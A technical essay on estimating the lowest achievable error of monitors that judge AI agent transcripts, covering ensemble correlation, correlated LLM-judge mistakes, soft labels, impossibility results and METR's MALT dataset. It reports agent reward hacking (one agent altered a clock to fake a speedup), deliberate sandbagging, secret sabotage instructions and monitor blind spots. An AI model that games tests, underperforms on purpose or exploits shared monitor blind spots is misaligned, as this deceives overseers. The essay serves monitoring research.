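In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh start from a classifier whose estimated probability is η plus noise. The noise shifts the point at which the estimate crosses one half. Near that point the two classes are almost equally likely, so a small shift adds little error. Doubling the shift doubles both the number of wrong decisions and the average error each one adds, so the excess error grows with the square of the shift. The expected excess error is therefore proportional to the variance of the noise.

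Averaging the probabilities from N classifiers reduces that variance. If the noise in any two of them has correlation δ:

ensemble error = floor + excess × (1 + δ(N − 1))/N

Here the excess is that of a single classifier. Tumer and Ghosh used this relation in *Estimating the Bayes Error Rate Through Classifier Combining* to work backwards from the two measured error rates to the floor. If r is the fraction (1 + δ(N − 1))/N, then:

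floor = (ensemble error − r × single error) / (1 − r)

Suppose five monitors are each wrong on 14% of runs and their average is wrong on 11%. The estimated floor depends heavily on δ:

| Correlation δ | Share of the excess that remains | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.3% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 6.5% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 84% | below zero |

The same two error rates could come from monitors that would gain almost nothing from more averaging or from monitors that could avoid nearly all their errors. Sampling error also matters a great deal at high correlations. If δ is 0.7 and the true ensemble error is 12% instead of 11%, the floor rises from 1.5% to 5.7%.

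A developer cannot measure δ directly because it is the correlation between the monitors' deviations from η, and η is unknown. The correlation between the monitors' mistakes is easy to measure, but using it in place of δ gives wrong answers.

For example, suppose the best decision has a 10% chance of being wrong on every run, so the floor is 10%. Five monitors each depart from the best decision on a random 5% of runs, independently of one another. Each monitor is wrong on 14% of runs, and their majority vote is wrong on 10.1%. The correlation between any two monitors' mistakes is about 0.6, even though their departures are independent, because nearly all the monitors are wrong whenever the label goes against the evidence. The formula gives a floor below 2% if δ is set to 0.6, but 9.1% if δ is set to the correlation between departures, which is zero. The second estimate is much closer to the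 true floor, even though the formula is for averages and not votes.

Tumer, Bollacker and Ghosh, in *A Mutual Information Based Ensemble Method to Estimate the Bayes Error*, replaced the correlation with a measure of how much one classifier's output reveals about another's, which they report is more reliable. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation Using Classifier Ensembles* adds a method based only on how often the classifiers disagree, and reports that the ensemble methods outperformed existing ones on data with a known irreducible error. However, counting disagreements won't detect a blind spot that monitors share, because they agree on the runs it affects.

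The formula also assumes that the classifiers are unbiased, meaning that their deviations from η average to zero. Tumer and Ghosh give a longer version with a term for bias. If all five monitors have the same bias, averaging does not remove it, and the short formula includes it in the floor. When δ is 0.5, the whole 6.5% could come from a mistake that all five monitors make, such as classifying an unsafe action as safe because of the agent's false explanation.

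### How correlated are language models' mistakes?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between the mistakes of language-model judges that choose the better of two responses. In the main panel of five open-weight models with two prompts each, the average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.21. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in a general benchmark, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56. On pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

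A common summary of such results is the effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between mistakes. This is the reciprocal of the fraction in Tumer and Ghosh's formula, with ρ in place of δ. The ten open-weight judges counted as about 3.5 independent votes, and the three stronger ones as about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

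*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide how two short texts were logically related, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On three datasets, the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. On one of these datasets, all nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. Methods that weight the judges more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes, even when given the correct answers.

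If monitors' deviations from η are as correlated as these mistakes, an ensemble's error can level off far above the floor. As N grows, the remaining share of the excess approaches δ. With a floor of 2% and an excess of 12 points, a correlation of 0.56 would keep the ensemble's error above 8.7% however many similar monitors the developer added.

A more varied ensemble may do better. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between a strong model's mistakes and an open-weight model's was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general pairs, against 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. The mixed panel did better on the safety pairs, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

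Using these correlations to estimate a floor is much harder to justify. In the five-monitor example, a δ of 0.21 implies a floor of 9.3% and a δ of 0.60 implies 4.6%. The judges compared short texts, so monitors that read long agent transcripts might have quite different correlations.

Label errors may also account for part of the measured correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this test on the open-weight panel, whose members were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so wrong labels accounted for few of the judges' apparent mistakes.

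The same doubt is greater for the safety pairs, because the three strongest models matched the labels on only 71% of them. The models may make the same errors about harm, or they may apply a different standard from the people who supplied the labels.

### Averaging the doubt in repeated labels

A soft label gives the probability that a case is harmful instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If a developer knew the exact probability, η, for each run, they could estimate the floor by averaging min(η, 1 − η), as Ishida and colleagues proposed, without comparing runs or monitors. With 1,000 randomly chosen runs, the estimate would be within about 2.1 percentage points of the floor with 95% confidence, however long the transcripts were.

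Nobody knows η exactly, so the usual substitute is the share of raters who call a run harmful. This works if each vote is an independent draw that comes out "harmful" with probability η. Even then, having few raters makes the estimated error floor too low. With one rater there is no disagreement, so the estimated floor is zero. Three raters split two to one with probability 3η(1 − η), and the minority share is then one third, so a run contributes η(1 − η) on average. With three raters, the hypothetical company would estimate a floor of 7.7% instead of 10.5%. That estimate is exactly half the limiting error of the nearest-neighbor rule.

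Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, derive limits on this bias. With m independent votes per case, the estimate is never too high on average. For a case with posterior η, it is too low by at most the smaller of these two amounts:

η(1 − η) / (m|2η − 1|) and √(π/(2m))

When the evidence clearly favors one side, doubling the number of raters halves the upper limit on the bias. For a push with η = 0.3, the bias with 50 raters is at most about one percentage point. When the odds are even, the bias shrinks much more slowly. Fifty raters will rarely split exactly 25 to 25, so their average minority share is about 44% instead of 50%.

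The developer doesn't know which runs have even odds, so Ushio and colleagues also give a limit on the bias that requires only an upper bound on the floor, such as the error of the best existing classifier. For a set of photographs with about 50 votes each and a classifier error of 0.05%, this limit is 0.28 percentage points, compared with 55.7 points for the earlier limit by Ishida and colleagues. But if the best monitor's error is 10%, the new limit is 6.6 points even with 50 raters per transcript.

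Because this bias makes the estimate too low on average, the estimate gives a lower bound on the floor, apart from sampling error. This holds only if the votes are draws from η.

### An estimate above a model's error

CIFAR-10H adds 47 to 63 human labels to each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Ushio and colleagues reduced the task to telling animals from other objects, then estimated the irreducible error by averaging the share of labels that disagreed with the majority on each photograph. Their estimate was above 0.05%, the error that a neural network called a Vision Transformer had already achieved. The estimate was therefore too high, unless the network's low error was due to chance or overfitting.

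Ushio and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a difference in how people made the two sets of labels. CIFAR-10's creators searched for photographs by class name, shrank them and then asked people to remove the mislabeled ones, so the original labels largely reflect what the full-size photographs showed. The CIFAR-10H raters saw only the shrunken versions and had to guess what some of them were. Their votes measured people's uncertainty about blurry images, but the network could extract more from the same pixels than people could.

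### Why calibration isn't enough

Correcting the soft labels using known outcomes may help, but even perfectly calibrated labels can give the wrong floor. Labels are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the runs labeled 0.3 are in fact harmful. Ushio and colleagues give a simple example in which half of all cases belong to each class and the two classes never look alike, so the floor is zero. If every case is labeled 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, but the estimated floor is 50%.

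The same problem arises when a developer uses a monitor's own probabilities as soft labels. Suppose the company's monitor cannot distinguish pushes from credential transfers. It gives both a 56% probability of harm, which is correct for the two groups combined, and gives routine edits 1%. The monitor is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities give an estimated floor of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 22.5%, more than twice the true floor of 10.5%.

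That 22.5% is the monitor's own error rate, and the match is no coincidence. Among the runs that a calibrated monitor scores at c, a share c are harmful. If it flags runs with scores above one half, it is wrong on a share min(c, 1 − c) of them. Averaging over all scores gives both its average doubt and its error rate:

average of min(c, 1 − c) = monitor's error

A calibrated monitor always appears to have reached the floor, however poor it is. The calculation gives a valid upper bound on the floor but can't detect any error above it.

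Ushio and colleagues propose isotonic calibration, which requires soft labels to rank the cases correctly but doesn't require their values to be accurate. The method sorts the cases by soft label and finds the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities that fits the known outcomes with the least squared error. For each case, it takes the smaller of the fitted probability and one minus that probability, then averages the results.

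If a higher soft label always means a higher η, the estimate converges to the floor. The error bound shrinks as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Random noise in the soft labels adds an error that more cases cannot remove. When the soft labels come from rater votes, the standard deviation of that noise can reach 0.22 with 5 raters per case and 0.07 with 50.

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, calibration lowered the estimates to far more plausible values, but the results still depended on the method. On Fashion-MNIST, a method that sorts soft labels into 25 bins gave an estimate well above the error of a trained network. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods in tests that added known amounts of label noise and checked whether the estimates rose as they should.

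Assuming the ranking condition for a monitor means assuming most of what a developer wants to prove, because a monitor whose scores rank all runs correctly by η is already the best possible one, apart from its cutoff. The company's monitor fails the condition because it gives pushes and transfers the same score. Isotonic calibration would leave its scores at 1% and 56% and give 22.5% again.

Human votes might rank runs better than the monitor does, but the guarantee holds only if the ranking is perfect. The developer knows that the ranking is wrong if an existing monitor has a lower error than the calibrated votes, as the Vision Transformer did with the uncalibrated votes on CIFAR-10H, but the ranking may be wrong even if no monitor does.

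### Raters of agent transcripts

People who rate agent transcripts may be less certain than the evidence warrants. They may lose track of a long run or not know what a command does, and their votes will then split even when the transcript contains enough information to determine the correct label. As with CIFAR-10H, the estimated error floor will be too high, so a developer may give up on a monitor that could still improve.

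Careful raters can cause the opposite error. Only 30% of the company's pushes are leaks, and nothing in the transcript shows which ones. Raters who understand this will all vote "harmless" on every push, because that is the more likely answer. They will also agree on the edits and the transfers, so the estimated floor will be zero when the true floor is 10.5%. Asking for probabilities instead of votes avoids this problem only if the raters know how often such pushes leak code.

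If the company defines a harmful run as one that a randomly chosen reviewer would call harmful, the share of reviewers who call it harmful equals η, and a transcript that splits them 60–40 contributes 40% to the floor. If the label is instead the majority opinion of a fixed panel whose members would always judge the same transcript the same way, the text determines the label, and the floor is zero even if the panel splits 60–40 on some transcripts.

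The raters must also see the same information as the monitor. Ushio and colleagues applied their method to 32,829 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, using the average review score as the soft label and acceptance as the outcome. Review scores influence acceptance, so they contain information that the paper does not. The result therefore measures how well scores predict decisions, which may differ from how well an ideal reader could predict them from the paper alone. Ratings of agent runs would have the same flaw if they helped determine the final labels.

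Language models can easily supply many votes, but their shared mistakes make the labels look more certain than they should. In one dataset, when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on an answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, although a soft label based on their votes would give it a probability of 100%. Asking one model many times doesn't help, because the variation among its answers measures the model's randomness.

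Model raters can also make a monitor look better than it is. Kim and colleagues found that a language model grading others overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. If models like the monitor produce both the soft labels and the final labels, the monitor's measured error and the estimated floor can both be low, and close together, while all the models miss the same harmful runs.

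## How far can an estimated floor be trusted?

All the estimators described so far can put the floor too high when their assumptions fail. A better estimator would not remove this risk, because if no transcript repeats, any set of labeled transcripts is compatible with a floor of zero, and only an assumption about how labels depend on transcripts can rule that out. Tests on real data show how far off the estimates can be when the assumptions don't hold.

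### Upper bounds need few assumptions

Testing a monitor on runs that were not used to build it gives an estimate of its true error, and the floor cannot be higher than its true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its expected value. With 1,000 independent runs, the monitor's true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. This holds for any monitor and for transcripts of any length, provided the runs come from the right population and have correct labels.

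If a developer tests many monitors on the same runs and keeps the best, that monitor's measured error tends to be too low. A wider margin allows for this. The margin is 5.8 points for the best of 45 monitors, the number of prompt and model pairs in the search by Storf and colleagues, and only 9.2 points for the best of a million. So if the best of 45 monitors is wrong on 12% of the runs, the floor is at most 17.8%, with the same confidence.

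No comparable margin exists on the other side.

### Two companies with the same data

At a hypothetical company, every transcript contains evidence that points clearly to one label, but the true label contradicts that evidence on a random 10% of runs. No monitor can do better than follow the evidence, so the floor is 10%.

At a second company, the transcripts contain the same kind of evidence, which is also misleading 10% of the time, but a fixed rule determines the exceptions. It is as if someone had tossed a weighted coin for every possible transcript before the first run and written the results in a list. The same transcript always has the same label, so a classifier that contained the list would never be wrong, and the floor is zero.

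As long as no transcript repeats, nobody can tell from the data which company the transcripts came from. At both companies, each new transcript has a 10% chance of being an exception, whatever happened on earlier runs. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because each run reveals only its own entry in the list.

An estimate of 10% is right for the first company and 10 points too high for the second. An estimate of 5% is 5 points off for both. Any method the developer uses has an expected error of at least 5 points, either for the first company or for some version of the second company's list.

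Lower bounds do even worse. A method whose lower bound is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible population almost never returns an informative one. At the second company, the only correct lower bound is zero, so the method must return zero at least 95% of the time. The first company's data look the same, so the method must return zero at least that often there too, even though the floor is 10%.

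The gap between the possible floors grows when the evidence appears useless for predicting the labels and the labels look like fair coin tosses. The floor is then 50% if the labels are random, and zero if a fixed list determines the label for each case. For any estimation method and any sample size, there is some population for which the estimated floor is off by almost 25 percentage points on average.

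Less exotic rules can have the same effect as an arbitrary list. This matters because one could object that no real process labels transcripts from such a list, and that no developer could find it anyway, which would be a limit on what anyone can compute rather than the floor. The label on many runs might instead depend on an unusual port number or on the order of two options in a command, and the exceptions would look random until somebody noticed the detail. A developer may have good reasons to believe that no such detail exists, but those reasons come from knowledge of the agents and the labels, not from the sample.

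### Convergence without a deadline

Some estimators do approach the true floor for every population as the sample grows. One example is the error of a nearest-neighbor vote in which the number of neighbors increases, but more slowly than the number of runs. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no estimator can do this at a guaranteed speed. Choose any estimator and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that shrinks to zero, however slowly. Then there is a population for which

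E|estimate − floor| ≥ aₙ

at infinitely many sample sizes n. For example, the expected error could keep returning to 1/log₁₀ n or more, which is 17 percentage points at a million runs and 8 points at a trillion.

In the example of the two companies, a large enough sample would eventually contain repeated transcripts, and defeating the estimator again would require a harder population. In the theorem, a single population causes trouble at ever larger sample sizes, because some views are always too rare to have repeated yet, and the share of runs with such views can shrink as slowly as one likes. This doesn't depend on high dimension, since the theorem holds even when each view is just a whole number.

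*The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) ext
ended the result to the prediction of numbers. It concludes that without further assumptions "one cannot trust any estimate" of the lowest achievable error, no matter how large the sample is or how many simulations support the method. A simulation shows only how an estimator behaves on the populations chosen for it.

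Noshad et al. and Yasaei Sekeh et al. proved convergence rates only for sufficiently smooth distributions, so their results don't contradict the theorem.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Devroye and colleagues make smoothness precise by assuming a limit, K, on how much η can change per unit of distance. They also modify the nearest-neighbor method. Each run gets a nearby partner, and the partners are arranged so that every run is the partner of exactly one other run. With yes-or-no labels, their estimate amounts to counting how often partners have different labels. On average, this share is:

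share of disagreements = R_NN + average of (η(x) − η(x′))²

R_NN is the limiting error of the one-nearest-neighbor rule, and x and x′ are the views of a run and its partner. The last term is a square, so the estimate of R_NN is never too low on average. The ordinary nearest-neighbor error can be too low on average when harm is rare. But the last term can make the estimate too high, which makes the lower bound on the floor too high as well.

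The last term is at most K² times the average squared distance between partners. If partners are 0.1 apart and η changes by at most 1 per unit of distance (K = 1), the estimate of R_NN is at most one percentage point too high. But if a single command can turn a harmless run into a harmful one while moving its embedding by only 0.01, K is at least 100. The limit on the error is then at least 10,000 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

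The partners also get closer only slowly as the collection grows. When each run is described by five or more values, the guaranteed error shrinks at the same rate that Snapp and colleagues found for the ordinary nearest-neighbor method. That rate is far too slow to be useful for typical text embeddings.

The developer would still have to know K and can't learn it from the sample. At the first company, η can change as gradually as the evidence does, while at the second it jumps between 0 and 1 from one transcript to the next. The two companies' data look the same, so a developer can't use the data to confirm that η is smooth.

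Repeated cases provide a guarantee without assuming smoothness. If the developer could draw a second, independent label for the same transcript, the two labels would disagree 18% of the time at the first company and never at the second. With fifteen such transcripts, the chance of at least one disagreement at the first company would be about 95%. However, the second label has to be a new draw with probability η, and votes by human or model raters often don't meet that condition.

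A developer can also create repeats by reducing each transcript to a few features, such as the list of programs that the agent ran. Many runs will then look identical, and counting their labels gives the floor for a monitor that sees only those features. A monitor that reads the whole transcript may do better, so this number is only an upper bound on the floor for full transcripts.

Researchers can also calculate the floor exactly when they know the process that generates the data, including the probability of each label. But an exact floor for artificial transcripts applies to real ones only if text and harm are related in the same way in both.

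### A related limit on testing whole models

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses a similar argument about the overall risk of a model. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the inputs in testing but at least a share δ in deployment. L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester observes the model on m random test inputs and then estimates its risk in deployment, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least:

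(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that none of the m tests contains a trigger when triggers have probability ε. If no test contains a trigger, the tests cannot distinguish the two models. If triggers make up 0.1% of test inputs and 50% of deployment inputs, and L is 1, then after 100 tests the estimate is off by at least 11 percentage points on average.

This result concerns estimating how risky a whole model is, not labeling single runs. The estimate is difficult because tests rarely include the inputs that matter, but more tests can overcome this. About 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. At the two companies, the runs already come from the right population, and more of them don't help unless transcripts repeat. A monitor on a deployed model also receives data on how the model behaves on triggers, so the result doesn't set a lower limit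 on the monitor's error. Srivastava adds that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

### Testing estimators with added label noise

An estimator might still work well in practice, since real data may be smoother than the worst case. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true floor of a real dataset. Most earlier tests therefore used synthetic data, often drawn from bell curves with no more than eight values per example. Renggli and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy to pass, because one can usually find settings that produce the known answer.

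Their framework, FeeBee, instead adds a known amount of label noise to real datasets. With probability ρ, it replaces a label with one drawn at random from all C classes. If the original floor is R*, the new one is:

new floor = R* + ρ(1 − 1/C − R*)

Each replacement label is equally likely to be any class, so the best decision for each example stays the same. That decision is wrong with probability R* on the unchanged labels and 1 − 1/C on the replaced ones, and the formula is the weighted average of the two. For the hypothetical company's 1,000 transcripts, replacing 20% of the labels would raise the floor from 10.5% to 18.4%.

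The original floor is unknown but lies between zero and the error of the best existing classifier. This gives a range for the floor at every level of label noise. For the IMDB movie reviews, the lowest error that Renggli and colleagues list is 3.79%, so with half the labels replaced, the floor must be between 25% and 26.9%. Any estimate outside the range is wrong. FeeBee measures how far the estimates fall outside the range, averages this over all noise levels, and rescales the result so that 0 is ideal and random guessing scores 1.

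Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three text datasets. The table gives the scores of the lower bounds on five of them, using the best embedding and settings for each score:

| Estimator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbor | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Several nearest neighbors | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
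| Spanning tree | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| One-neighbor error inferred from several neighbors | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Class shares among neighbors | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | no result | 0.42 |
| Extrapolation to unlimited data | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Kernel density | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The simple neighbor methods and the tree did best overall. Kernel density, which estimates how common each kind of example is in each class, did worst on most datasets. The leading methods did much worse on the two text datasets, IMDB and SST2, than on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With two classes, a score of 0.25 means that the lower bound was outside the possible range by about 6 percentage points on average.

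For the simple neighbor methods and the tree, most of this error came from lower bounds that were too high. With one common text embedding, the one-neighbor lower bound on IMDB averaged about 6 points above the floor's highest possible value.

The scores in the table are also optimistic, because Renggli and colleagues chose the embedding and settings after seeing them. They then tried a rule that needs no scores, choosing whatever gave the lowest estimate on the original data. This worsened the score by at most 0.01 for the one-neighbor method and the tree, by up to 0.14 for the method with several neighbors, and by up to 0.59 for extrapolation. Kernel density on CIFAR-100 went from 0.31 to about 1, the score of random guessing. Some settings push an estimate toward zero regardless of the data, and the rule selects those settings.

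The neighbor methods did better with embeddings from pretrained networks, while extrapolation did best when a further step reduced the data to a few dimensions.

None of the seven estimators was clearly best for upper bounds. On the Yelp reviews, logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, gave a much better upper bound than the one-neighbor method, scoring 0.10 against 0.38. Renggli and colleagues also multiplied logistic regression's error by a constant, either 0.8 or 0.95, to get a lower bound. Both constants gave a worse lower bound than the one-neighbor method, and there is no theory for choosing the right constant for another dataset.

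FeeBee can expose a bad estimator, but an ideal score doesn't prove that an estimator is accurate. Suppose the best known monitor is wrong on 10% of runs at both companies in the earlier example, so the floor at each could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. An estimator that reports 10% and follows the added noise perfectly gets the ideal score at both companies, even though the second company's floor is zero.

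The test shows the same weakness on real data from Yelp. The best known error there was 27.8%, which leaves a wide range of possible floors. The method with several neighbors scored a perfect 0.00, although Renggli and colleagues point out that it clearly had trouble following the rising noise. Changing the best known error by up to 25% hardly affected the results on the other datasets but made the Yelp results much less certain. The test is therefore least informative for tasks that existing classifiers do badly, where a developer most needs to know the floor.

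### Images with a known floor

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, avoided the problem of the unknown starting point by generating their own images. They used normalizing flows, networks that turn random draws from bell curves into images through reversible steps. A reversible transformation never merges two different cases, so the floor for the images equals the floor for the bell curves, which they could calculate. They could set this floor to almost any value by changing the spread of the bell curves.

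Leading image classifiers came very close to the calculated floor in some cases but had substantial excess error in others. The floors are exact for the generated images but not for the photographs that the networks learned from, because the networks only approximate how real photographs vary.

### A floor that attackers tried to beat

An estimated floor has had practical consequences before, in computer security. Tor is a network that hides which websites its users visit. In an attack called website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper who cannot read the encrypted traffic can still record the timing, direction and number of data packets, and train a classifier to guess the page from them. Defenses disguise the traffic to make the attacker's error floor as high as possible.

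Researchers used to rate a defense by testing it against known attacks, which left open whether a better attack would succeed. *Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) proposed rating defenses by an estimated lower bound on the error of any possible classifier. Cherubin estimated this bound by applying Cover and Hart's formula for the one-nearest-neighbor error to 90 visits to each of 100 pages, where random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time.

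The bound depends on the features that the attacker extracts from the traffic, such as packet counts and the lengths of bursts. Cherubin computed it for the features of five published attacks, with these results for plain Tor traffic and three defenses:

| Attack whose features were used | No added defense | Decoy Pages | Tamaraw | WTF-PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL (2006) | 20.8% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 69.8% |
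| VNG++ (2012) | 17.2% | 74.9% | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| k-NN (2014) | 6.2% | 42.6% | 69.0% | 60.2% |
| CUMUL (2016) | 7.3% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 54.9% |
| k-FP (2016) | 8.2% | 56.2% | 69.0% | 48.6% |

Decoy Pages loads a second page in the background, Tamaraw sends packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, and WTF-PAD fills gaps in the traffic with dummy packets. In 2012, the estimated bound for Decoy Pages would have been about 75%. Two years later, a new set of features reduced it to 43%, although the defense had not changed.

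Cherubin observed that the features had improved little against most defenses since 2014, and suggested that further improvement might be difficult. If so, a bound based on the best known features would be close to a bound on all attacks. The figures support this argument for Tamaraw but not for WTF-PAD, whose bound fell with every new set of features.

A valid lower bound for the complete packet record would also be valid for any features extracted from it, because extracting features can never lower the floor. Cherubin tried to estimate such a bound, but the estimates came out higher than those based on the best features, so they were invalid as lower bounds for the complete record. The estimates failed because each visit had so many values that 9,000 visits were too few for the nearest-neighbor error to get near its limit. This left only bounds that applied to certain features.

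An older method had a similar problem. Cai and colleagues counted an error only when different pages produced identical traffic, so their method relied on exact repeats. When it compared only the numbers of packets in Cherubin's data, it gave a lower bound on error of 91% for Tamaraw, but an existing attack, VNG++, was wrong only 86.6% of the time. When it compared all the information available to an attacker, exact matches became rare and the bound dropped to 11%.

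Cherubin checked the nearest-neighbor bounds in two ways. At every training set size, the bound was below the error of the attack that used the same features, and the estimates seemed to level off as the data grew. Both checks can expose an invalid bound, but a bound that is too high can pass them if the existing attacks are weak and the estimates fall slowly. Another estimator, which used the votes of several neighbors, failed the first check. It should approach the floor from below, but its estimates were above the error of actual attacks when the number of neighbors was the square root of the sample size.

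A year later, *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Imani and colleagues, 2018) presented a stronger attack, a neural network that learned its own features from the raw sequence of packet directions. Its error rate in identifying the site was below 10% on visits that used WTF-PAD, compared with Cherubin's estimated lower bound of 48.6%. On Tor traffic without an added defense, its error rate was below 2%, compared with an estimated bound of 6.2%.

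This tests the bound only loosely, because Sirinam and colleagues collected their own traffic, with 1,000 visits to each of 95 sites, and different sites or defense settings can change the floor. But a larger training set cannot explain an error below a true floor, because the floor already allows for unlimited data. The result is consistent with Cherubin's theorem, which covers only attacks that use the chosen features. Still, anyone who had taken 48.6% as the limit for all attackers would have greatly overestimated the protection WTF-PAD offered.

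Average bounds can also hide weak points. Cherubin considered an attacker who only wants to know whether a user is visiting one particular page, so random guessing is wrong half the time. For Tamaraw, the bound averaged 12.7% over the 100 pages but was only 2.9% for the easiest page, and no other defense had a higher bound on its own easiest page. Decoy Pages had the highest average bound on this task, though it had the lowest bound of the five defenses when the attacker had to identify which of 100 pages the user was visiting.

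Cherubin describes two situations in which a bound would not depend on the choice of features. In one, the defense draws its disguises from known distributions, so its designer might be able to calculate the floor directly. In the other, the attacker sees so little that the nearest-neighbor method works on the complete record. For agents, the second situation would correspond to a monitor that receives only a few fields for each action, such as the tool name and destination type. An estimated floor for that monitor could be quite reliable, but it would not apply to a monitor that reads the whole transcript.

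## How could the floor be measured on agent transcripts?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the irreducible error for monitors of real agent runs. Developers do report how often their monitors are wrong, and researchers have applied the estimators to images, movie reviews and network traffic.

Some papers state the relevant limits for agents without estimating them. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the total variation limit on detection rates to automatic checks on agents. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that representing a run as a graph allows a lower Bayes error than representing it as a sequence.

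The closest work is *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), which built a benchmark whose floor is known in advance. An assistant answers one customer while another customer's private data is in the same system, and a monitor reads the exchange and judges whether the answer leaked that data. Some leaked values look just like the correct ones, so no monitor can do better than guess on them. Others are the wrong kind of value, such as the blood type "O+" given as a delivery address, and a 20-line program catches them all. Xu could set the balanced floor anywhere from zero to 50% by changing the mix of these two types of leak.

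When the floor was 50%, nine language models had a balanced accuracy of about 50%, the best possible. When the floor was zero, they averaged 60.9%, leaving about 39 percentage points of excess error. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was of the right kind, raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs of values that had a natural order, so a crude rule could beat guessing. Two leading language models missed this flaw and classified the leaks in all 40 categories as undetectable from a single exchange. Xu repaired the benchmark and withdrew three findings. The repaired version still uses synthetic exchanges, and Xu did not test it with a real agent framework.

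### METR's transcripts and monitors

The MALT dataset, from the AI evaluation organization METR, shows what an estimate on real agent runs would involve. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, and 7,179 of the transcripts are public. METR looked mainly for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the test instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. It compared both with 1,014 runs that reviewers had confirmed as benign:

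| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of examples | 103 unprompted runs | 1,505 runs with prompts to misbehave |
| Best monitor's AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate | 87% | 78% |
| Balanced error at that setting | 9% | 13.5% |
| Effect of hiding the agent's reasoning | little difference | worse detection |

On these runs, with the agents' reasoning included where available, the balanced floor is at most 9% for reward hacking and 13.5% for sandbagging, apart from sampling error. METR gave every monitor model the same prompt and did not refine it. It expects that better prompts, fine-tuning and more capable models could improve the monitors substantially. One weaker monitor scored a run 0 even though the agent had altered the clock to make its program seem 1,000 times faster. The altered code was in the transcript, so this miss was excess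 error.

### Choosing the view and the label

To estimate the floor, a developer first has to choose the view and the label. MALT allows views with and without reasoning, but only 4,426 runs include reasoning. The label is harder to choose because several reasonable definitions of harm give very different floors.

Suppose a company secretly instructs an agent to sabotage its task in 100 runs and gives no such instruction in another 100. The transcripts fall into three groups, and nothing in a transcript distinguishes it from others in its group:

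| What the transcript shows | Secret instruction | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 50 | 5 |
| A failed attempt to do damage | 20 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | 30 | 95 |

The agent did damage by accident in five runs, and it ignored the secret instruction in 30. The floor depends on what the company calls harmful:

| A run is harmful if | Floor |
|---|---|
| it did damage | 0% |
| the agent tried to do damage | 2.5% |
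| the agent had the secret instruction | 17.5% |
| the agent had the instruction and succeeded (other instructed runs excluded) | 3.3% |

The third definition gives a high floor because 30 of the instructed runs contain only ordinary work. The fourth excludes those runs and the failed attempts, so it describes a different population. Storf and colleagues used this kind of definition because they could not tell failed attempts from ignored instructions.

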